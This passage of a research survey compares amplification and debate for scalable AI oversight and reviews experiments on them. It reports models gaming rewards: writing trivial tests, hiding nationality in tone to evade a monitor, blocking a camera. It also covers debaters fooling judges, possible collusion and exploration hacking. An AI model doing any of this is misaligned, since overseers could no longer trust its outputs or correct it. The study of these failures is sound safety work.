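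Irving and colleagues propose asking the judge for an opinion after each statement. If the judge is still changing sides at the end, the debate was too short. This check catches some questions that need more time, but it misses obfuscated arguments. In the 100-step debate, the judge usually sees one true step after another and settles on Alice's false answer.

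## Where do the two protections fail differently?

Suppose the worker who tests 1,021 in the prime count wrongly reports that it is not prime, so the total comes out as 171 instead of 172. The other 2,046 workers do their jobs correctly, but ten of them still report a number that is one too low because they add up what they receive.

Limits on time, input and reward don't prevent this mistake, because it didn't come from a worker searching for a bad outcome. In debate, the same mistake would produce a false count that Bob could expose.

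### One wrong answer among 1,024

People could check the tree by testing numbers picked at random. A hundred picks have about a 9% chance of including 1,021. For a 90% chance, people would have to test 922 different numbers. If the range went up to about a million, a hundred picks would find a single wrong answer about once in 10,000 attempts.

Amplification's training also covers only a sample of questions. If "Is 1,021 prime?" never comes up, nobody corrects the model's answer. Sampling a larger range doesn't help, because the person adds up the model's subanswers without testing them. In the discussion with Irving, Christiano warned that training may never reach an error buried deep in the tree, but a debater could learn to steer toward it. He said this had been his main argument for debate in 2015.

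Suppose Alice claims 171 and gives counts of 97 and 74 for the two halves. Bob knows that the upper half contains 75 primes, so he disputes it. He disputes the upper half seven more times, which leaves 1,021–1,024, and then the lower half twice. After these ten choices only 1,021 is left. The judge tries the eleven primes up to 31, finds that none divides it evenly, and declares Bob the winner. With a range of about a million, Bob would need twenty choices.

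In the Future of Life Institute interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving said that people can trust amplification if all the subanswers are correct. That is hard to achieve. If each worker at the bottom of the prime count is wrong 0.1% of the time, independently, there is only a 36% chance that none makes a mistake. But a strong debater can find a false subanswer if there is one. Irving concluded that if strong debaters never find one, the whole tree is right.

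### If the opponent does not know where the error is

Debate's advantage here comes entirely from what Bob knows. If he knows that 171 is wrong but has to guess which half to dispute each time, he reaches 1,021 in one debate out of 1,024 on average. A hundred such debates have about a 9% chance of finding the error, the same as a hundred random checks, but they take more work.

Even partial knowledge helps a lot. If Bob picks the right half 70% of the time, he finds the error in 2.8% of debates. Over a hundred debates, he would find it at least once about 94% of the time, provided he doesn't keep making the same wrong choices. If he picks the right half 90% of the time, he finds the error in 35% of debates.

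Under the rules that Li and colleagues propose, Bob can be uncertain which part of Alice's argument is false. The 2018 proof requires him to identify that part, but here he only has to understand the argument's structure well enough to sample the parts that matter. In the prime count, this means choosing between the halves at random, which again finds the error once in 1,024 debates. Their lower bound limits what a checker can do without further knowledge. Suppose an argument fails if any one of 1,024 answers is wrong, and the checker can learn those answers only by asking a person. If it asks 100 questions, its acceptance rate for some false version of the argument will be within ten percentage points of its rate for the true one.

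A less exact claim, like the earlier one about 66 papers, is easier to check. If Alice lists 172 numbers to show that there are more than 100 primes up to 1,024 and her claim is false, checking one of those numbers at random exposes her at least 41% of the time.

Bob may also make the same mistake as Alice. If both are copies of a model that mistakes 1,021 for a composite number, both answer 171 and have nothing to dispute. Irving considered it an important open question whether agents would tend toward such ties, giving the same answer even when it is slightly wrong. Debate then misses the error, as amplification does, because nobody checks 1,021.

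### Refuting a lie and asking the right question

According to Irving and colleagues, debate assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie when a person judges, while plain amplification assumes that lying is harder than questioning a lie when people both judge and ask the questions. In amplification, a person therefore has to think of the question that would reveal a mistake, whereas in debate the person only has to recognise the mistake when an agent points it out.

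In the prime count, asking the right questions is easy because repeated halving covers every number, so someone always asks about 1,021. Other tasks have no complete list of questions to ask. Irving gave the Future of Life Institute the example of an experiment in which researchers answered job advertisements with pairs of résumés identical except for the name. Applicants with white-sounding names were significantly more likely to get a call back.

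Suppose an amplification tree evaluates one of these résumés. The workers ask about the applicant's education and experience, and none of them wants to discriminate. But the name slightly influences many of their answers, and nobody thinks to ask whether it does. A debater could raise that question, though this helps only if the debater notices the bias and the judge accepts the criticism.

Irving doubted that people could learn to split questions reliably without missing anything important. In discussions with him, Christiano and Andreas Stuhlmueller leaned toward asking about methods first. A worker might ask "What would be a good way to decide where to go on vacation?" before considering any destination. Irving thought this could quickly turn into a mess of questions about questions, whereas a debate can start with a destination such as Bali or Alaska. He wanted people to use the simplest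 reasoning a task allows, because they are likely to do it better.

### Many possible subquestions

Debate also works better when a question has very many possible subquestions. Irving estimated that a person splits a question into two to ten parts, while a debater can reply with any sentence.

Suppose there are 1,000 vacation destinations. To find the best one, an amplification tree needs ten layers if each worker compares two destinations, or three if each compares ten. A debate needs only Alice's choice and Bob's reply. With a million destinations, the tree needs twenty or six layers respectively, but the debate still needs only two statements. In Irving's notation, the tree's depth is O(log *n*), which means it grows with the logarithm of the number of possibilities *n*, while the debate's depth is O(1), or constant.

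Debate has this advantage only when one example can settle the question. The prime count takes ten rounds in debate too, because a total depends on every number. Irving and colleagues point out that the same is true of averages and other statistics.

Irving described a shorter game for averages to the Future of Life Institute. Alice says that the average person is 1.6 metres tall, someone picks a person at random, and Alice loses points according to the square of the difference between her figure and that person's height. Her best strategy is to give the true average. The game would not help much with an exact count. Alice could state the proportion of numbers up to 1,024 that are prime, and the game could compare it with 1 if a randomly picked number is prime and 0 if it is not. If she based her answer on 171 primes instead of the correct 172, she would lose only about a millionth of a point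 more on average.

Short debates also depend on Bob being capable enough to find Alice's errors. Irving imagined a world with exactly one black swan. If Alice says there are none, Bob can refute her in one statement, but only if he knows where the swan is. A complete amplification tree could divide the world into ever smaller regions until some worker looked at the right lake. Irving thought this might be amplification's biggest advantage. However, it requires the complete tree, and a model trained on only part of it may also miss the swan.

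### Arguments that go in a circle

Amplification can also go wrong if workers don't always split a question into smaller ones. Suppose one worker has to count the primes up to 1,024. It asks for the number up to 2,048 and the number between 1,025 and 2,048, and subtracts: 308 − 137 = 171. Another worker, which has to count the primes up to 2,048, asks for the numbers in the two halves and adds them: 171 + 137 = 308. Both totals are one too low, but neither worker's arithmetic reveals the error because each total is calculated from the other.

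Both calculations are correct, but both answers are wrong, since the true totals are 172 and 309. The answers support each other, as would any two numbers that differ by 137. Neither worker can notice the problem, because each sees only its own question and the answers to its subquestions. Adding layers to the tree doesn't help, because the workers just go around the circle more times and the result still depends on a guess at the bottom.

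In debate, the transcript shows the whole path. If Alice defends 171 by citing 308, and then defends 308 by citing 171, Bob can point out that she is back where she started. If the circle is too long to fit into the debate, he can't show this, but he can argue that the debate is too short to settle the question. Alice would also be hurt by the rule from the physics debates that deducts points for examining a claim, because she would keep losing points without ever reaching a claim that the judge could check.

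Amplification can avoid going in circles by requiring every subquestion to be simpler than the question it came from. Halving a range meets this requirement automatically. For a question such as whether a law is fair, it is much less clear which subquestions count as simpler. Christiano's unfinished measure of complexity was an attempt to define "simpler".

### Pressure to persuade

Debate rewards agents for persuading someone, which gives it a weakness that pure imitation lacks. An imitating model learns to give the answer that a person reached with the help of subanswers. If people misjudge one question in a thousand, the model will copy those mistakes, but it has no incentive to look for more of them, whereas a debater can win by steering debates toward the questions that people misjudge. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes a similar effect in AI-generated research,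 where optimisation pressure concentrates mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

Irving and colleagues acknowledge that training an AI to be as convincing as possible sounds much like training it to deceive. They rely on the opposing agent, Bob, to expose any deception. They add that agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning can also learn to fool whatever scores them.

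A debater can persuade a judge more easily if it knows what the judge is thinking. Irving told the Future of Life Institute about an informal debate on quantum computing in which he argued for the true answer. The judge misunderstood the question early on but said little, so nobody corrected the mistake, and the honest case became harder to make. Irving concluded that it may be important for judges to take part in the discussion. But whatever they reveal can also help a dishonest debater exploit their biases. He still thought experiments should give the debaters as much information as possible. If debate is safe only when the agents know little about the judge, it may not be safe with very strong agents.

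Developers do have one way to notice this kind of manipulation. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* points out that they can always see which questions trained debaters bring to the judge. If many debates end on the same strange question, people can investigate it, although they still need a way to find the right answer.

### Amplification with reinforcement learning

Amplification avoids the pressure to persuade only while the model learns purely by imitation. Christiano doubted that this would work for long answers. A model that writes an answer piece by piece has to predict how the person would continue from each unfinished version, which may be harder than producing a whole answer. This was one of his reasons for wanting to add reinforcement learning. In the version he described to Irving and Dai, training works like this:

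1. The model gives two answers to a question.
2. The person asks the model subquestions to help decide which answer is better.
3. The training program rewards the model for giving answers that the person prefers.

Christiano called this "very similar to debate". The main difference he saw was that people in amplification judge each subanswer as if its question were the original one, while a debater chooses each subanswer to support their original answer. In the prime count, a worker asked whether 1,021 is prime gains nothing from a total of 171, but once Alice has claimed 171, she has a reason to say that 1,021 isn't prime.

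*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares what the two kinds of amplification would approach with unlimited data, model size and training time. Training by imitation leads to HCH, a tree made up entirely of people. Developers can influence what those people do, so they can hope that all the optimization in the tree comes from people they trust. Training for approval leads to a tree with models between the people. Each model tries to maximise the approval of a person who consults an earlier model, itself trained the same way. Showing that this tree is safe would require ruling out that any model wins approval with answers that merely sound good, which Hubinger thinks would be quite difficult.

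He also thinks these models might help by suggesting ideas that no person would have had but that people can recognise as good. A bad idea does limited harm if it fails as soon as someone tries it. If its flaws take years to appear, as they might in a transit plan, the method will look better than it is.

Hubinger mentions one way to get back to HCH. The person decides on an answer before seeing the model's, then scores the model by how close it came. This removes the reward for persuasion, but also the reward for ideas the person would not have had.

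Reinforcement learning therefore weakens a central premise of the locality argument, that distillation adds no problematic optimization. A model trained for approval searches for answers that people will rate highly, and some may mislead them. Developers can no longer argue that a worker is harmless because it copies a harmless person, but they can still limit its time and input, and reward each answer separately so that it has no reason to make long-term plans.

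### The full computation and the trained model

Irving and colleagues match amplification to the definition of PSPACE as recursion of polynomial depth, and debate to its definition as games of polynomial length. The two definitions agree only if every worker and every player is perfect. For the prime count, amplification adds up the answers for all 1,024 numbers, so one wrong answer can make the total wrong. Debate follows ten disputes down to one number, and can reach the wrong result if a player misses a single objection.

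Irving later described both methods as shortcuts for evaluating a computation too large to run in full. He split the question of their safety in two: whether the full computation is safe, including versions of it with small errors, and whether training produces one of those versions.

The mistake about 1,021 is a failure of training, because people who tested every number themselves would have reached 172. The answer 171 is close enough for estimating how common primes are, but not for finding out whether the total is even.

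Suppose that people believe 91 is prime and get every other number right. If they counted all the primes, they would get 173. Amplification trains the model to answer 173, and in debate Alice wins with 173 because the judge agrees with her about 91. Both answers are wrong even though training worked perfectly.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* states Irving's first condition as a requirement that *M*(*H*) be safe, where *M* is the full computation and *H* is the human judgments it uses. *M* can repeat a question if people make random mistakes on it, but if they are always wrong, *M* must use a different question, such as whether 7 × 13 is 91. Irving was particularly concerned about automated safety research, since many organisations plan to supervise it with scalable oversight and people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

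The same faults affect the two methods as follows:

| Fault | Amplification | Debate | Would people notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is wrong about one number, such as 1,021 | The total is wrong unless training happens to correct that answer | Bob exposes the error if he knows where it is | Only in debate, if Bob finds it; 171 looks as plausible as 172 |
| Both debaters make the same mistake | Does not apply | They give the same wrong answer | No, unless someone checks independently |
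| Nobody thinks of the question that would reveal a bias | The bias affects the final answer | A debater can raise the question | Only if a debater raises it and the judge accepts the criticism |
| Two false answers support each other | Each worker sees a correct calculation | Bob can point out the circle if it fits into the debate | Usually only in debate |
| People are wrong about a question, such as whether 91 is prime | The model copies the mistake | Debaters steer toward the mistake and win with it | Perhaps in debate, if many debates end on the same question |
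| Training rewards persuasive answers | Happens only with reinforcement learning | Happens from the start, with Bob as the safeguard | Quickly if someone can test the answer; otherwise perhaps only after years |

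## What have experiments measured?

Most experiments on amplification and debate have measured accuracy, or how often a model or judge reaches the right answer. Few have measured safety, meaning whether a model stops doing something harmful that its training would otherwise reward. Both safety arguments are about what workers and debaters are trying to do, but accuracy tests record only their answers.

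### Amplification on five puzzles

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues tried amplification on five puzzles that a computer can solve exactly. One was a sum over up to 64 inputs, similar to the prime count. In another, each of 64 items points to an item, and the model has to find where a chain of up to 63 jumps ends. To follow 32 jumps, a worker asks where 16 jumps lead, and then where 16 more lead from there. The other three puzzles were to work out variables defined in terms of one another, measure distances in a network, and find the root of a branching diagram.

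In the amplification experiment, a short program split the questions instead of a person. Training called the program between 6,000 and 24,000 times per puzzle, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of solved examples. The model trained by amplification learned the puzzles almost as quickly as with supervised learning, using about twice as much computation per question, even though it was never given the answers to questions that needed splitting.

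These results concern accuracy. The loop can keep improving without an outside score, so on these puzzles amplification added more accuracy than distillation lost. Christiano and colleagues note that the experiments don't show whether people can split real tasks.

The experiments didn't test safety, but one puzzle shows how easily a search can become part of a tree. To find the next point on a short route, the program sometimes compares the model's suggestion with a random neighbouring point and keeps the one the model rates as closer. This is a small version of the best-of-three search that Christiano considered as dangerous as reinforcement learning, though it is harmless in a puzzle about distances.

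### Subquestions in separate contexts

By 2023, language models could split questions themselves. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of prompting a model to reason before it answers: reasoning step by step, splitting the question and answering all the parts in one context, and splitting it and answering each part in a separate context. A context is the text that a model can see while it writes, so separate contexts put the model in the position of a worker with limited input.

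The researchers used 1,200 multiple-choice questions to measure accuracy and faithfulness, which is whether the reasoning a model writes down is what led to its answer. In one test of faithfulness, the user suggested a wrong answer. In another, the researchers put a mistake into the model's reasoning to see whether its final answer changed.

| Method | Correct answers | Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | Final answers that change after a mistake in the reasoning |
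|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 86.0% | 21.3 points | 9.6% |
| Subquestions in one context | 85.6% | 29.1 points | 28.7% |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 9.2 points | 33.6% |

One question was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. A copy of the model that is asked only when The Shins formed isn't shown that the user expects the answer "no". Splitting the question without separating the contexts made the model more likely to follow the user's suggestion, so the protection came from limiting what each copy was shown.

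That limit lowered accuracy by about four points. Radhakrishnan and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the original question. Dai had raised a similar worry, that small pieces would leave out what a worker needs. The benefit also depended on the kind of bias. When the correct answer to every example in the prompt was "A", there was no clear difference between the three methods.

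Faithfulness is more closely related to safety than accuracy is, because people can't supervise a model by reading its reasoning if something else determines its answers. But separate contexts only keep out influences from the input. A bias in the model itself is present in every context, because the same model answers all the subquestions.

### Rewarding one step at a time

The most direct test of a limit on reward comes from *MONA*, a method in which an overseer approves each step separately. The researchers compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks they built, where an agent could earn a high reward by cheating over several steps. They measured safety only by whether this kind of cheating disappeared.

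In the first task, a language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It earns one reward for writing correct tests and another for passing them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, some of which shared the same answer, and then a program that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a high reward but did badly on better, held-out tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs. It gained nothing from making the tests easy, because the reward for the program did not affect how it learned to write tests.

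The second task involved hidden messages. A model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text whether to grant the loan. In the made-up data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

Ordinary reinforcement learning produced a model that scored higher than it could have without using applicants' nationality, yet almost never set off the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. In one example, it described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, this model's performance fell sharply, while that of the model trained with MONA stayed about the same.

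The third task was a simple grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead used one box to block the camera and then pushed both boxes into the hole for a double reward. An agent that considered only the current step and was guided by the overseer's approval pushed in one box.

The overseer must judge steps without seeing their results. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model finished the task. The agent learned to slip nationality into the summary so that the copy could use it, and the cheating returned.

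How much MONA reduces performance is harder to judge from these tasks, because in all three the extra reward lost under MONA came from cheating, and in the programming task real performance improved. The researchers still expect MONA to rule out some good plans in other tasks, such as AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a blunder. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, since people can still notice and correct most cheating.

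The results also leave much of the case for amplification untested. Both language-model tasks had only two steps, and neither involved a tree. MONA does not prevent cheating within one step, such as a program that simply stores the expected answer to each test. It also removes only the incentive that comes from the reward, so a model that already had a harmful goal could still pursue it over many steps.

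### Judges who each see one step

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested bounded steps and opposition together, with people in every role. In the game it had designed the year before, a judge who could read at most 650 characters questioned two experts about a longer text. One expert was honest and the other was trying to mislead. Whenever the judge asked a question, a new judge decided in the same way which expert's answer to believe.

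The 2020 experiment used written arguments about film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a review, made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and supported the claim either way with subclaims and quotations. Another expert chose quotations to rebut each step. Each judge saw only one step and its rebuttal, and the claim passed only if the judges accepted every step.

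In Ought's experiment, people who saw no argument identified 20 of 51 claims correctly, no better than guessing. With subclaims and rebuttals, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69%. Rejecting every claim would have been 51% accurate. But Ought chose the rules for combining the judges' opinions after seeing the data. Under two other rules, accuracy was 59% and 55%.

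The mistakes show a difficulty in combining the two protections. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats", and the evidence that they were older was spread over the whole review. The rebutting expert knew the claim was false but could not show it in a short quotation. Under one set of rules, nine false claims passed. In eight of them, judges had overlooked that important evidence was missing, which an opponent can't show by quoting. Ought suggested letting opponents explain their objections, which would help but would also give each judge more to read.

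This experiment measured accuracy under deliberate deception, so it is better evidence about safety than the five puzzles are. But people played both experts, and nobody trained the false expert over thousands of games to find what judges overlook.

### Debates about images and hidden texts

The earliest test of debate used pictures of handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues trained a judge to recognise a digit from a few pixels, then had two debaters take turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but could not lie about them, so the experiment measured how well an honest agent can select evidence when the evidence is reliable.

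Two studies from 2024 used language instead of pixels. Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a text that the judge couldn't read. They found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. A larger study led by Zachary Kenton at Google DeepMind added mathematics, programming and logic problems, which the judge could see in full. On these, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

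*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests that some of the gains with hidden texts came from debaters finding evidence for the judge rather than from better checking of arguments. A debater can also refute a false claim about a text by quoting it, but the physics debates that revealed obfuscated arguments had no text to quote.

All of these experiments measured accuracy, though Khan's result about persuasion is also relevant to a safety worry because it suggests that pressure to persuade need not make judges worse. But in that experiment, the truth was written down where both debaters could see it.

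### Judges weaker than the debaters

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also reports its own tests, in which the judge saw everything and had to decide whether a stronger model's solution was right. The tests used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. They mainly compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for its own solution without a reply. Debate added a critic that could agree or disagree.

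A critic raised judges' scores in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong solutions, which matters for training because accepting a wrong solution teaches the model that such solutions are good. Debate made no measurable difference in the other two pairings. The critic in those pairings was hardly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and judges tended to summarise its objections without checking them.

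One critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further replies had no measurable effect. In theory, each added round of debate should let the judge settle harder questions. These tests provide no evidence of this, although replies might matter more for debaters trained to use them.

Checking doesn't always help a judge, however. The online post *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* describes an experiment in which judges that could look up a few facts failed more often than judges that could look up none, by up to 7.5 percentage points.

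People and models may also respond to debate differently. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports experiments in which 507 people judged claims on topics such as supersonic aircraft. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. After consultancy, accuracy was 48.8%, slightly lower than it had been before consultancy.

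The improvement is encouraging, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two claims. When the researchers asked about a related claim that the debate hadn't covered, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could easily be due to chance. Results for AI judges varied by model. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall was not statistically significant.

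Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how oversight changes as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees grows. They used Elo ratings from chess, where a player rated 400 points above another should win about ten games out of eleven. They gave models a rating for general ability and separate ratings for four games between an overseer and a system trying to defeat it. They then estimated the overseer's chance of success at a gap of 400 points in general ability.

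| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater who is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate's large apparent lead is misleading because a judge who picked a side at random would succeed 50% of the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. Debate has therefore lost nearly all of its value at this gap. More hopefully, on one set of questions, stronger judges did better while stronger debaters became no better at defeating them. This may be partly because a stronger model makes the honest side stronger too.

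The estimates by Engels and colleagues cover a chain of overseers, in which each model supervises a slightly stronger one. Amplification's rounds have a similar structure, and every step has to succeed. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, a chain of ten succeeds only about 60% of the time. Engels and colleagues calculated the chances for a chain from single games, without running a whole chain. They warn that mistakes at one step may affect the next.

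### Training the debaters

Most of these experiments used models without debate training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, however, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model to play both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. For each problem, a weaker model voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes she won, and Bob's was the remaining share. For comparison, the researchers also trained Alice without Bob. They used the correct answers only to measure the results.

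Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy eventually fell, because she was learning to convince the judge of wrong answers. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. Her accuracy peaked at 72.6% without Bob, 74.7% with him, and 77.3% when training used the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training with the correct answers.

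For safety, the two-point gain matters less than the judge's continued reliability. On questions without known answers, developers couldn't see when accuracy had peaked, so they wouldn't know when to stop training. The result is the best evidence so far that an opponent can protect a judge during training. However, debate used a quarter of the usual learning rate and spent about half of its training on Bob, which makes it harder to tell how much of the delay in cheating was due to Bob's criticism.

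The protection also depended on the rules. In early runs, Bob could write as much as he liked, and he soon won almost every debate with long critiques, whether or not Alice was right. A 150-word limit stopped this, but it also kept him from explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic trained without such limits will probably learn to fool the judge. They report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), solutions became more accurate, but the critic exploited the judge with baseless objections. Both experiments contradict the hope that competition alone makes honesty the winning strategy.

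Kenton and colleagues found that an even weaker judge was easier to fool, but that letting Alice reply to Bob made up for this. They also started some runs with a prompt that made the model misbehave. Training still raised its accuracy, and debate increased the gain. These runs test safety, but a prompted goal may be much easier to train away than one that a model has learned and conceals.

### Why right answers are weak evidence of safety

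Perfect accuracy on a test with known solutions can't show whether developers have built an amplification tree that answers honestly or one that searches for the answer people will rate highest. Suppose both trees have to count the primes up to 1,024. If people know that there are 172, they rate that answer highest, so both trees give it. The trees differ only on questions where people prefer a false answer, and a test with known solutions leaves those questions out.

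Rare failures are hard to detect even when the test includes the right kind of question. If a system answers 1,000 questions without a harmful answer, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Over a million questions, that rate would produce about 3,000 harmful answers. The calculation assumes that the test questions are a random sample of those the system will face, an assumption that fails if a worker or debater behaves differently when its answers can't be checked.

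Tests of debate provide even less evidence about collusion, because most of them assign the debaters opposite sides. The judge's accuracy then shows how well debate works if the debaters oppose each other, but that opposition is one of the premises in question. Engels and colleagues explicitly leave out debaters who cooperate to deceive the judge. The mathematics debates reward Bob for opposing Alice, but a wrong answer to a mathematics problem gives them no shared benefit.

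Debaters that collude might barely affect the results. If they cooperated in one debate out of a thousand, the judge's accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. In a test with 1,200 questions and an accuracy of about 80%, chance alone typically moves the result by more than one point.

Nor would accuracy reveal the exploration hacking that worries Buhl and colleagues, since scores level off whether or not a debater is holding back.

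The loan experiment revealed more because the researchers changed one detail, nationality, and checked whether the decision changed too. This showed what the model was using, which its score alone could not have shown. But the researchers knew which detail to change because they had designed the data to encourage the model to use it. If an amplification tree or a pair of debaters had a goal that nobody had thought of, developers would first have to guess what to look for.

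## What happens when an opponent is added to amplification?

Amplification can miss an error deep in the tree, while debate gives agents a reason to persuade people. Several designs add an opponent to amplification to try to catch more errors while keeping amplification's safety. They differ mainly in what the opponent does and what training rewards it for.

| Design | What the opponent does | What training rewards it for |
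|---|---|---|
| Trained Questioner (2018) | Writes the subquestions | Exposing the Answerer's mistakes |
| Adversarial amplification (2019) | Chooses which subquestion a person works on | Predicting how good the model's answers are |
| Synthesis of amplification and debate (2020) | Argues against another debater | Winning in front of a judge |
| Market making (2020) | Gives a person new arguments | Moving the person's opinion away from a prediction |

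An opponent that only predicts errors gains nothing by misleading a person. One that earns its reward by changing a person's opinion might.

### An opponent that asks the questions

In the plain amplification that Irving and colleagues describe, the Questioner learns to write subquestions by imitating a person, so it tends to miss what the person would miss. In 2018 they suggested training the Questioner against the Answerer instead. The Questioner might then learn to ask questions that no person thought of, such as whether the name on a résumé influenced a score.

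Training needs a way to detect the Answerer's mistakes. One way is to reward the Questioner when the Checker's combined answer differs from the Answerer's direct answer. Suppose the Answerer answers that there are 171 primes up to 1,024, but gives the correct counts of 97 and 75 for the two halves of that range. A question about the halves exposes the contradiction, and the Answerer learns to answer 172.

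But the Questioner could also earn this reward by confusing the Checker. If the Answerer correctly says 172, the Questioner can ask about the ranges 1–509 and 509–1,024. The correct counts are 97 and 76, which add up to 173 because 509 is prime and belongs to both ranges. A Checker that doesn't notice the overlap accepts 173, and the Answerer learns the wrong total from two correct subanswers. A person might ask for overlapping ranges by accident, but a Questioner with this reward would learn to do it whenever it worked.

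The Answerer and the Checker still learn by imitation, so only the Questioner loses that protection.

### An opponent that chooses where to look

Hubinger (2019), in *A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA*, uses an opponent to direct people's attention. "IDA" stands for iterated distillation and amplification. One model answers questions, and an adversary learns to predict how good each answer is:

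1. A person receives a question and either answers it or asks two subquestions.
2. The model answers both subquestions, and the adversary scores the answers.
3. A person works on the subquestion whose answer has the worse score, following the same steps. The model's answer to the other subquestion stands.
4. The person uses the two answers to answer the original question, or asks two more subquestions.

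The model learns from the final answers, and the adversary learns how far the model's answers were from them. In the prime-counting example, people handle only the 11 questions on one path from the top to the bottom of the tree, instead of all 2,047. If the model is wrong about whether 1,021 is prime and the adversary's scores lead toward that number, a person checks the number and corrects the model.

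Hubinger mainly wanted to save human time. He also expected the adversary to help people inspect a finished answer, because they could follow its scores toward a probable error without reading the whole tree. This resembles Bob's role in debate, except that the adversary makes no arguments to the person. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* warns that a main system is more likely to exploit a helper that directly supplies its training signal. Here the model learns from the answers, not from the adversary's scores, so it has little direct incentive to fool the adversary.

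The adversary can choose only among subquestions that people have asked, so it doesn't help if nobody asks about the name on the résumé. It also treats people's answers as correct, so if people believe that 91 is prime, it learns to give that answer a good score. Because it learns from past corrections, it may overlook a kind of mistake that nobody has corrected yet. Hubinger adds random noise to its choices, so people sometimes work on the subquestion whose answer looked better.

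Hubinger also described three ways an adversary could make amplification less safe. The model and the adversary might become unequal in strength. He suggested preventing this by letting each consult the other. They might also have goals of their own and cooperate to keep people away from a particular question. The noise wouldn't reliably stop them, because it reverses the choice less often the further apart the two scores are. Finally, as with RSA-2048, the adversary might be unable to find harmful reasoning even if it tries. Hubinger had no solution to the last two problems, and stressed that he was not proposing a way to build an aligned general AI.

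### Amplification with a reward for winning

*Synthesizing amplification and debate* (Hubinger, 2020) gives the opponent a voice. Each debater is a person who can consult the model, and so is the judge. The model learns from three signals:

- An imitation loss, which grows with the difference between the model's own answer and the answer of a person who consults it.
- A debate reward, which depends on who wins.
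- A penalty for potentially catastrophic behaviour, as estimated by a person who consults the model.

One simple way to combine them is to train the model to minimise

*L* = α*L*<sub>imitation</sub> − (1 − α)*R*<sub>debate</sub> + *P*,

where *P* is the penalty and α is a weight between 0 and 1. If α is 1, the model learns by imitation, apart from the penalty. If α is 0, it learns from debate. Developers can change α during training, or require a minimum standard of imitation and maximise the debate reward within it.

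The length of the debate is a second control. After each argument, a person who consults the model decides whether the argument answers the question well enough. If the debate always stops after the first argument, the method becomes plain amplification. Hubinger considered this an advantage, because the opponent would speak only when amplification was not working. But the decision to stop depends on the same people and model that produced the argument. If they are confident that there are 171 primes, the debate ends before the opponent can dispute that number.

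A reader of the proposal doubted that debate's equilibrium would survive with a person between the model and the game. The reader imagined a model advising someone who plays rock-paper-scissors and is biased against paper. When the model recommends paper, this person plays rock a third of the time. The best strategy is to play each move equally often, so the model has to compensate for the bias:

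| Move | How often the model recommends it | How often the person plays it |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | 50% | 33% |
| Scissors | 33% | 33% |
| Rock | 17% | 33% |

A model that imitated the person's play would recommend each move a third of the time. The debate reward and the imitation loss therefore favor different advice. The reward trains the model to choose advice for its effect on the person, which is harmless in this game but is also how a model would learn to manipulate someone.

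Hubinger replied that he mostly wanted training to end with amplification, so a change in debate's equilibrium didn't worry him much. He also expected that with enough training the model would behave almost like a person consulting it, which would restore the equilibrium.

In the overview of 11 proposals, Hubinger acknowledges that rewarding a model for changing what a person does might encourage it to trick that person. The reward might also teach the model to present information clearly, which would make the model easier to oversee. He was unsure what would happen to abilities learned from a reward once developers reduced its weight to zero, and the same uncertainty applies to a habit of misleading people. With α at 1, a perfect model would only imitate, but a real one might keep some of what it had learned earlier.

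### Predicting what a person will believe

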